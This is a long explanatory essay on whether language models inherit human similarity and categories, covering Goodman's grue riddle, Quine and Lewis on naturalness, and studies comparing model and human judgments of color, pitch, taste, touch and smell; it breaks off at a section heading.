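# Whether Language Models Inherit Human Similarity and Categories from Human Text

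## Similarity, naturalness and how a model could inherit them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of that text, and it reflects how they sort things. Robins and penguins are both called birds, and limes and grass are both called green, but no ordinary word covers only penguins and grass. When researchers give language models the similarity tests that psychologists give to people, the answers often resemble human ones, even when the models learned from text alone.

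Such groupings help fix what a word means and determine how a learner generalizes. Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom will avoid others that look like it, but not every food they ate on the same day of the week. If language models group things as people do, people can teach them with a few examples and expect them to generalize as intended. That expectation can fail if the agreement is shallow or later training erodes it. Philosophers use "naturalness" for whatever makes some groupings better suited than others to carry meaning and support prediction. They came to the subject through a puzzle about emeralds.

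### Goodman's riddle

In the mid-1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two statements predict different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100. Examining more emeralds before then does not help us choose between the statements, because each new green emerald fits both.

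Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen", and could make the same objection to our word. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts Goodman's conclusion that we favor "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice, and that this may be an accident of history.

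Appealing to simplicity has the same problem. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that anyone can combine all of a theory's assumptions into one new symbol, Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0, so that every theory counts as making a single assumption. He proposes comparing theories only in vocabularies whose basic quantities can be measured directly, with each measurement giving a central value and an unbroken margin of error around it. He also grants that seventy years of work have produced no solution that philosophers widely accept.

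The same problem arises with any finite set of examples, not just emeralds, because the examples all belong to many categories at once. A child who sees three robins and hears the word "bird" has also seen three animals smaller than a cat, and three things that were in the garden before lunch. Children still learn the right category, so something besides the examples must determine which one they choose.

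### Two answers: the learner and the world

Willard Van Orman Quine argued in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that the learner determines which similarities count. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he imagines an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle. It will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because it finds the ellipse more like the circle. Without some such spacing of qualities before any learning, a creature would find all stimuli equally alike and could never form a habit. A similarity space is a map in which things that a person or a model treats as alike lie close together, and Quine claims that people start life with a rough one. He thought natural selection had shaped it. In another extract, reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that a person's sense of similarity changes as they mature,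 and that science eventually replaces it with standards further removed from the senses.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) argued that the world itself determines which properties count toward similarity. He started from the idea that any class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. Any two objects therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike, so counting shared properties cannot explain resemblance. Lewis concluded that there must be a small minority of natural properties, which make things resemble each other when shared and matter to what things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. A few properties, such as electric charge, may be perfectly natural. Being metallic is somewhat natural, and grue is much less so.

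Lewis then used naturalness to explain meaning. Hilary Putnam had argued that if an interpretation of our language only has to make our best theory true, countless interpretations will qualify. If "green" stands for grue, for example, everything we truthfully say about the color of things examined before 2100 remains true. Lewis replied that reference depends partly on what speakers do and partly on how eligible the candidate is, and that natural properties are more eligible. An interpretation on which a word stands for grue is to that extent worse than one on which it stands for an ordinary color. He applied the same reasoning to arithmetic, using "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 once the numbers pass some bound. A pupil's past sums may not rule out quaddition, but it is "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the default interpretation. A person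 can still mean quaddition, or grue as Goodman's readers do, but it takes deliberate effort.

Later writers call this reference magnetism. In the simplest version, what a word means depends on a balance between how people use it and how natural its candidate meanings are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis offered this version as a toy theory that was close enough to the truth for his argument with Putnam.

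### A feature of the world, or of a species?

The two answers leave open whether green is better than grue in itself or only for creatures like us. Lewis and his followers hold a strong form of the first view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, the more natural of two properties would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed. Sceptics reply that people are projecting their own concerns onto the world. They think nothing of theoretical interest separates green from grue apart from relations that depend on us, such as which word has the shorter definition in our language.

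Quine's view falls somewhere in between. He thought our sense of similarity works because it fits real regularities, but he did not think it copies the deep structure of things. *Simple Colours* (2009) starts from his line "Colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as willing to grant only that some kinds are relevant to particular purposes, though facts about nature may well make them relevant.

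Green is an awkward example for Lewis. On his view, one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter definition in perfectly natural terms, which he expected physics to supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theodore Sider's worry that green and grue might both need infinitely long definitions in such terms, which would make them equally natural. It also reports Brian Weatherson's point that being electrically charged is presumably much more natural than being green, yet a reasonable person does not seem to need less evidence to be convinced that all emeralds are charged than that all emeralds are green. If that is right, a property's fitness for prediction is not simply its closeness to physics.

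A wider complaint is that nobody has an independent test for naturalness. *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* (Kawczyński, 2026) collects several versions of it. Michela Massimi, for instance, argues that what counts as natural depends on the theory, so the property of position may be natural in classical mechanics but not in quantum field theory. Kawczyński leans towards Ruth Millikan's account, which ties meaning to the functions that evolution has selected. On that account, the history of a species would help determine what its words mean.

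Both camps can agree that grue is a bad category, so grue is a poor way to decide between them. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light but not red, would have no more use for grue than we have, but it might draw the line between green and blue somewhere else. Human-relative naturalness is naturalness that depends on human senses, interests and habits of grouping. The exact border between green and blue is plausibly natural in this sense, but the advantage that both colors have over grue probably doesn't depend on us.

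Research on image classifiers shows that a model-specific grouping, one that models use and people do not, can still help with prediction. Image classifiers can be misled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered for that purpose. In the best-known example, a network labeled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. Most researchers thought such errors came from noise that the networks had memorized. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that gave evidence against this. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well, and removing the features that people cannot recognize made networks harder to fool but less accurate. The features evidently helped prediction, and Buckner asks whether they are real properties that humans cannot perceive or artifacts of the method,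 like lens flare in a photograph. These were image networks from 2019 or earlier, and language models may behave differently.

### How a language model is built

Engineers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's embedding. (A list of numbers that represents a whole passage is also called an embedding.) The numbers are random at the start of training, so "green" is no closer to "blue" than to "Tuesday". The model passes the embeddings for a stretch of text through many layers of arithmetic, which change each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training slightly adjusts the numbers throughout the model to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

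Similarity arises in training, without being an explicit goal, because words that appear in similar contexts require similar predictions. "Lemon" and "lime" both follow "a squeeze of" and come before "juice", so training pushes the numbers that represent them closer together.

The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences, another model's grades, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks of this kind have little to do with how people group things. The leading models of December 2026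 have had a great deal of post-training. Many also take in pictures and sound, and some of their training text came from other models. A finding about a text-only base model from 2023 may therefore not hold for them.

Goodman's riddle applies to a language model as much as to a child. Infinitely many generalizations fit the finite training text equally well but differ on new text. If the model ends up with one of them, its design and training must favor some generalizations over others that fit the same data. This tendency is a learning bias, and its human counterpart is Quine's innate spacing. In a language model, the bias must come from how the network and its training turn patterns of use into distances, because the initial embeddings are random.

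### How researchers measure similarity

The oldest way to measure similarity is to show people two items at a time and ask how alike they are, say from 0 to 10. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, so large studies often use a triplet task instead. The subject sees three items and picks the odd one out, or says which of two is more like the third. Because subjects don't give ratings, the experimenter doesn't have to work out whether one person's 7 means the same as another's 5.

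A researcher can ask a model the same questions in words, or take the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and compute how close they are. Closeness is usually measured by treating two embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Either method gives a table of the model's similarities, and the researcher calculates its correlation with a table of human similarities for the same items.

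The following numbers are invented, for four items.

| Pair | People's rating (0 to 10) | Model's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| lime, lemon | 9 | 0.80 |
| emerald, sapphire | 8 | 0.85 |
| lime, emerald | 6 | 0.20 |
| lemon, emerald | 3 | 0.25 |
| lime, sapphire | 2 | 0.22 |
| lemon, sapphire | 1 | 0.15 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.86, or 0.77 if only the order of the pairs counts. In an odd-one-out test, people and the model reject the same item in all four possible triplets, because the most similar pair in each triplet is the same for both.

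Yet this imaginary model misses a similarity that people see, the green that limes and emeralds share. People rate the lime as more like the emerald than the sapphire, by 6 to 2, while the model's numbers put it slightly closer to the sapphire. People and model also disagree about whether the lime or the lemon is more like the emerald. They agree on the other ten of the twelve questions of this form, because the model does separate fruit from gems. Its high scores came from the choice of items, since anything that can tell fruit from gems will score well on a list that mixes the two.

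In real studies, a model's correlation with human similarity ratings should be judged against how well people agree with one another. A correlation of 0.80 is excellent if two groups of people correlate at 0.82, but mediocre if they correlate at 0.97. Similarity also depends on the question. If asked only about color, the same people would rate the lime as more similar to the emerald than to the lemon.

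### Three things "inherit" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model inherits a human grouping if it can report that grouping, for example by answering as people would when asked which things are green or how similar people find limes and lemons. Text contains a lot of this information, and a person blind from birth can answer many of the same questions. A model trained on philosophy books can also explain what grue is and that people find it contrived, but this is not evidence of how the model itself would extend a pattern.

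A model may also organize its own representations by the grouping, so that green things lie together in its similarity space even when no one has asked about color. Embeddings are the usual evidence for this. A model can report a grouping without organizing its representations by it, or organize them by it without reporting it. It could state that limes are green while its embeddings have no color dimension, and post-training could change its answers while leaving most of the organization of its representations in place.

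The most demanding sense concerns generalization, where Goodman's riddle applies. The test is to give the model a few examples that fit both a human category and a strange one, and see which category it extends to new cases. A model that puts limes beside emeralds in its embeddings may still, after training on a handful of green things, generalize from the length of their names rather than their color. This sense matters most to anyone who wants to teach a model by example, and success at reporting is weak evidence for it.

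### Three explanations of agreement

When a model agrees with people, the simplest explanation is that it copies what they wrote. People write that limes are green, list birds together and compare one smell with another. If so, agreement should be strongest on the subjects people write about most. The model should also reflect the quirks of particular languages and repeat human mistakes, and removing the relevant text from its training data should weaken the agreement.

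Convergence is the explanation that fits Lewis's view. If the world has real divisions, any learner that predicts well will tend to find them, and people and models agree because both have found them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar realist view of human concepts, on which categories such as water and dog are useful because they track actual similarities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne extend the idea beyond humans, arguing that if there are intelligent beings elsewhere, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than for some gerrymandered class of three-to-five-sided figures. If convergence is the right explanation, systems trained on quite different material, such as photographs without captions, should learn similar representations, and some researchers report that they do.

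Agreement could also come from a shared learning bias. For example, people and neural networks might both tend to learn categories without gaps, and so arrive at the same generalization when the data fit several. Researchers can test this with invented material, which no past writing describes and about which there are no facts in the world. If the explanation is right, people and networks should still agree on this material, and their agreement should change when engineers change the network's design.

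The three are hard to separate, partly because they influence one another. If Quine was right, people's sense of similarity already reflects regularities that mattered to their ancestors, so a model that merely copies human text indirectly picks up some of the world's structure. Engineers also keep the network designs that do well on human text, which may unintentionally select for human-like biases. Human-relative groupings are therefore the most useful cases. If a text-only model puts the border between green and blue where English speakers put it, the structure of light does not explain the match, and copying becomes the leading explanation. If several models share a grouping that people lack, human text is unlikely to have supplied it directly, and Buckner's question about real features and artifacts applies again.

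## Color, pitch, touch and smell learned from words

Which colors people find alike depends on their eyes as well as on the light. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as similar and arrange colors in a circle. A model that learned this circle from text alone would have learned something about human vision.

### Color words in text-only models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this structure by comparing the embeddings of English color words with CIELAB. CIELAB is a color space whose three coordinates are lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose these coordinates so that the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look to people.

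To place words in this space, the researchers used a survey in which 51 Americans gave a one-word name to each of 330 color chips. The position of "green", for example, is the average position of the chips that people called green. The researchers kept the 18 most common color words. They took embeddings for these words from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all from 2020 or earlier. Each word appeared in the same set of short sentences, such as "the skirt is red", so only the color word could make the embeddings differ.

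This gave two tables of similarities among the 18 words, one from the model and one from CIELAB. The researchers compared them with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if both tables put all the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. The agreement was weak but not due to chance, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. BERT grouped the colors roughly as CIELAB does, with "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "gray". Within a group, the order of similarity did not consistently match CIELAB's.

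Much simpler methods did almost as well. Counting which words occur within three words of each color word scored 0.17. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding based on the words around it, scored 0.23, practically the same as BERT. Most of what these models captured about color similarity was therefore available from basic patterns of word use.

A second test produced more impressive results. The researchers looked for a linear formula that turns embeddings into CIELAB coordinates, and measured how much better it explained the real colors than scrambled ones. The advantage was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, where 1 would be perfect. But the simple methods scored 0.70 to 0.72, and much of the score may come from the survey rather than the models. Each chip's embedding was a mixture of the embeddings of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many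 people used each word. There were only 18 words, and each word's embedding had hundreds of numbers or more, so a formula could probably recover the colors from these mixtures even if the words' embeddings were arbitrary.

Cool colors such as blue and green fitted CIELAB worse than warm ones such as red, orange and yellow. Earlier research found that people communicate warm colors more efficiently in many languages, apparently because the objects they care about are more often warm-colored and backgrounds are more often cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that text reflects this bias. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", also fitted worse, while those that describe many different nouns fitted better. The copying explanation predicts these patterns, because they depend on how people use color words and not on the colors themselves.

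Newer models have given broadly similar results. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five text-only models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on people's descriptions of colors, such as "dark green". They used a different measure of agreement between similarity tables, again with 1 as a perfect match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, agreement with CIELAB peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer.

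Descriptions that contained a basic color word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. In several models the peak came at layer 0, which holds the embeddings before the model has processed them, and where "dark green" and "bright green" are probably similar mainly because they share a word.

The same study compared descriptions of the same colors in different languages. At layer 0, the similarity tables for two languages agreed with each other at 0.56 to 0.71, far better than either agreed with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages talk about color, and much less about how colors look. Still, the models contain more color information than these scores suggest. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the sixth layer of Mistral 7B, it told warm colors from cool ones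 with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But this information doesn't dominate the model's similarity space, so there is only modest evidence that text-only models organize color words as people see the colors.

### Matching colors without labels

CIELAB is only a stand-in for human judgment. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people directly. It used ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, who had judged pairs drawn from 93 colors on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated every pair from the colors' hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors on web pages.

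GPT-4's color similarity judgments correlated at 0.77 with those of people with typical vision. But CIELAB color distances reached 0.71, so it was not clear that GPT-4 had learned anything beyond what a standard formula would give. The researchers therefore tried a harder test.

To calculate a correlation, a researcher first lines up the two tables, so that people's rating of each pair stands next to the model's rating of the same pair. The labels do part of the work. Kawakita and colleagues took them away. Their program received two tables of dissimilarities between 93 unnamed colors and had to work out which color in one table corresponded to which in the other, using only the numbers. It did this by searching for the pairing that makes the tables fit best, which means minimizing

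Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

Here D<sub>ij</sub> is the dissimilarity of colors i and j in people's table, and D′<sub>kl</sub> is the dissimilarity of colors k and l in the model's. Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight the program gives to pairing i with k. The total is small if colors that are far apart for people have partners that are equally far apart for the model. The researchers then restored the labels and counted how many colors the program had paired with themselves.

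To pass this test, a model must give each color a distinctive pattern of distances to all the others, and that pattern must match the human one. If a model rates reds as similar to reds and blues as similar to blues, but treats all reds alike, its ratings could correlate highly with people's, yet the program could not tell its crimson from its scarlet. The invented ratings of a lime, a lemon, an emerald and a sapphire in the previous section also correlated well, but they would fail the test. Without labels, swapping the lime and the lemon fits better than the correct pairing, because people put the lime closer to the emerald while the model puts the lemon closer.

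| Compared with people with typical color vision | Correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue light) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The program correctly matched 85 of GPT-4's 93 colors, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. However, GPT-4's correlation was barely higher than CIELAB's. Hex codes are RGB values written in another form, so the low score for RGB shows that GPT-4 was not just computing distances from the codes. GPT-4's colors matched those of color-blind people no better than chance. Its similarities match those of people with typical vision specifically, who presumably wrote most of the text about color in its training data.

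A high matching rate is strong evidence, but a low one is hard to interpret because the test counts near misses as failures, and GPT-3.5's wrong matches were mostly between similar colors. The poor result for CIELAB also affects how we should read the earlier studies. If CIELAB agrees only roughly with human judgments, even a model that agreed perfectly with people would score imperfectly against it.

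Kawakita and colleagues measured the color similarities that GPT-4 reports. They could not examine its embeddings, and they say it remains unclear whether its internal representations resemble human ones. GPT-4 also may not have learned these similarities from words, because its training included images. GPT-3.5 is the better test of learning from text, and it matched only 11 of 93 colors. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) summarizes more recent work by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who used the same method to compare sixteen networks with people. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people. This fits the suspicion that training on pictures helps, although CLIP is very different from a chatbot.

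### Pitch, loudness, taste and the color wheel

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of asking GPT models about hex codes. The six modalities are color, taste and four that belong to hearing: pitch, loudness, spoken consonants and timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the similarity of two items from their descriptions, ten times for each pair. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

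| Modality | Items | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | about 0.9 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 14 colors | above 0.8 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The researchers collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants, so they could measure how well people agree on them. Ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants is about as good as anyone could expect. There is no such measure of agreement for timbre, so GPT-4's 0.42 there could reflect either poor knowledge or noisy data. Some of the high scores may also have been easy to get. For example, the eight tones in the loudness test differ only in decibels,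 so a model could probably do well by subtracting one decibel value from another.

Western listeners hear tones an octave apart as especially alike, even though tones separated by smaller intervals are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also rose sharply at exactly one octave, a pattern that subtracting the frequencies would not produce. When the researchers used GPT-3's ratings to draw a map with similar tones close together, the tones formed a spiral with one turn per octave, the shape psychologists use to describe human pitch perception. GPT-4's color ratings formed the color wheel.

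The color wheel is less surprising given the hex codes. Engineers designed the RGB system around human vision, and pure red is as far from green as from blue in that system, so the colors already form a loop. Music textbooks describe the octave at length, and when the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it wrote about octaves and frequency ratios. These results are good evidence that models can report human similarities, including ones that depend on human senses, but they reveal little about how models organize their own representations. No one asked the models to extend a new category from a few examples.

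GPT-4's training on images also complicates these results, but better learning from text is the more likely reason for its improvement over GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Marjieh and colleagues found that its correlation with human judgments was higher than the two older models' average by 0.15 for color, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. If images explained the improvement, it should have been largest for color, and images can hardly have taught GPT-4 about pitch. The older models, which had no images, also correlated with people at more than 0.6 on color.

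In another experiment, the researchers asked English speakers, Russian speakers and the models to choose one of 15 color names for each of 330 colors. Russian divides what English calls blue into *siniy* (darker) and *goluboy* (lighter). GPT-4 also made this division when it answered in Russian, but its color boundaries did not exactly match people's. Its most common answer was *goluboy* for 33 colors and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. In English, it called 46 colors turquoise, compared with 15 for people. On a scale where 1 means identical sorting, its agreement with English speakers was 0.59, while two other groups of English speakers agreed with them at 0.73 and 0.75.

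GPT-4 was given the same hex codes in both languages, so neither the colors nor the structure of light can explain why it divided them into different categories. It must have learned the Russian categories from text written by Russian speakers. This is the clearest case of copying among the color results, and the border it copied is the kind that seems natural only relative to a group of people.

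### What people born blind know about color

People blind from birth also learn about color mostly from what others say. Unlike a language model, they have other senses, bodies and people to talk to, but they show how much about color can be learned from language.

Blind people know a great deal about color. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green and that the colors form a circle. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same color and why. This casts doubt on John Locke's view that a blind person could never truly understand color. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind and sighted adults gave almost indistinguishable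 similarity judgments for words about seeing, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

Other knowledge is missing or weaker in blind people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when they sorted the same items into groups. They could report the colors without organizing their concepts by color, and the same may be true of language models. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that both sighted people and people blind from an early age tend to say that red is heavier than yellow, though the tendency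 is weaker in the blind group.

Researchers disagree about how much of blind people's knowledge of color comes directly from language. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in a letter that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Writers may not mention a color that sighted readers already know. Language does convey some color facts, though. For example, most blind people know that school buses are yellow.

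Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, traced how people could learn associations such as red with hot and blue with cold from text. They reanalyzed a study in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people rated nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. They also added ratings from 130 more sighted people. The blind and sighted groups' ratings were very similar, though blind people's ratings varied more from person to person. FastText embeddings trained on American fiction predicted both groups' ratings, with standardized effects of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

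They then deleted parts of the text and trained the embeddings again. Deleting every sentence that contained both a color word and a word from one of the scales, such as "red" and "hot", removed 1% of the text and made no measurable difference. They also asked people to name a word that connects each color with each quality, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting the sentences that contained the most common of these linking words removed 31% of the text and weakened the predictions substantially. The loss of text alone cannot explain this, because a different filter removed 80% of the text and weakened the predictions less.

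So a program can learn that blue is cold without reading that statement, because "blue" and "cold" both occur near "ice". Removing the relevant text weakened the agreement, as the copying explanation predicts. But copying need not mean repeating statements, since people also put the association into text unintentionally through what they mention together. The experiment used small word-embedding models and would be hard to repeat on a large chatbot, because retraining it after each deletion would cost far too much.

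In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a 2023 version of GPT-4 to guess how many colors various objects have. Half of the 60 objects work better with many colors, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies. The other half, such as an instruction manual or painkillers, don't benefit from having many colors.

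Individual blind people's guesses had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the sighted average, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people's guesses. GPT-4's guesses correlated at 0.50 with those of individuals in both groups. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colors to objects that benefit from being colorful. The researchers think blind people reason from an object's purpose. For example, a children's book will be colorful because children like color. GPT-4 may have learned such reasoning or imitated its results. When asked about a manual, it wrote that "most I've seen" have a base color and an accent color, which sounds like a sighted person's explanation.

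A finer comparison used pairs of matched objects, such as the two kinds of book. GPT-4's guesses about the difference within each pair correlated with blind people's at 0.60 but with sighted people's at only 0.23. Perhaps learners who depend on language make similar mistakes, but with 30 pairs the difference between these correlations could be chance. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, while Marjieh and colleagues say GPT-4 was also trained on images. If so, it is a poor stand-in for a learner without sight.

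### Touch, smell and movement

The studies so far covered colors, sounds and tastes. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the senses by asking about roughly 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Seven of the ratings, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is, were not directly about the senses. Six concerned the senses: touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body. The last five measured how much people experience a thing through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head.

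The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for the same kinds of ratings. The models at first responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. For each kind of rating, they then tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows how many kinds of ratings showed no evidence of lower agreement.

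| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory (7 ratings) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 ratings) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 ratings) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the two models trained only on text, fell short of the human level on every sensory and motor rating. But GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human average. The researchers suggest that the models fell short on the motor ratings because people rarely describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

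The researchers also combined each group of ratings into a similarity space. In the sensory space, for example, "pasta" lies near "noodles" if they get similar ratings on all the senses. For the GPT models, agreement with people was about 0.02 lower in the sensory space than in the non-sensory one, and about 0.21 lower in the motor space. For Google's models, it was about 0.23 lower in the sensory space and did not fall further in the motor space. All the models did best on the non-sensory ratings, but they didn't all get steadily worse from feelings to senses to movement.

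GPT-4 matched human ratings of how much a thing involves touch or smell much better than GPT-3.5 did. On touch, GPT-3.5's agreement with a person was 1.25 units of the typical spread below the human level, which is the agreement between two people, while GPT-4's was 0.43 units above it. On smell, GPT-3.5 was 2.26 units below the human level and GPT-4 was 0.30 units below. These ratings don't test whether a model can identify two particular smells as alike.

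Visual training may have caused part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of rating correlates with vision in the human data. People can often touch what they can see, so touch ranks high, while taste has almost no correlation with vision. Across the 18 ratings, the strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM 2. A model could thus have learned about touch indirectly from images.

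Images may not explain the newer models' gains, because those models differed from the older ones in many other ways, and the companies have not published the details. When the researchers compared the models with individual people, GPT-4's largest gain among the senses was in taste, from 2.79 units below the human level to 0.05. Pictures are unlikely to have caused that gain, which fits Marjieh and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 improved on pitch and taste as much as on color. The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed much like GPT-4.

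### Rating on request and answering freely

In all these rating experiments, the researcher chooses the dimension and the model supplies a number. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also examines what models mention without a suggested dimension. It repeats two psychology experiments on 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the first, people and models listed four properties or situations for an abstract noun, such as "justice". Coders sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word associations.

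For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers fell into each category and correlated the models' shares with people's. The best model reached about 0.38, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, and larger models did not do reliably better than smaller ones. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned sensory experience about as often as people, but for different nouns.

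The original participants were German speakers, while the models read English translations, which could have affected the comparison. But the second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result, 0.37 for the best models against 0.92 for people. Language models coded most of the answers, but the scores hardly changed when people coded the answers of three leading models instead.

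The same 21 models did far better when they rated nouns on given dimensions, such as color, touch, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, where people would score about 0.87, and larger models scored higher. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when listing properties.

When asked, a model can link a concept to a certain feeling and still leave that feeling out when it describes the concept. Most of the evidence on touch and smell comes from asking models for ratings, so it may overstate how much their ordinary output resembles human thinking. The listing experiments covered abstract words, however, so they don't show whether a model would leave out the color of a lime.

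Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two versions of Gemma 3, a small open model, with a technique that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose strength correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own answers did, including features for the senses, where both models' ratings fell far below the human level. The correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same human ratings to choose the best of many features. If the result holds in other models, a model's internal features may reflect how people experience things more accurately than its answers do.

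## Everyday objects and their categories

The odd-one-out task, unlike a rating scale, doesn't specify which features people or models should consider. Given a lime, a lemon and an emerald, one person picks the emerald because it isn't a fruit, and another picks the lemon because it isn't green. Researchers can use millions of such answers to work out which features people rely on and compare them with those a model relies on.

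### Sixty-six dimensions

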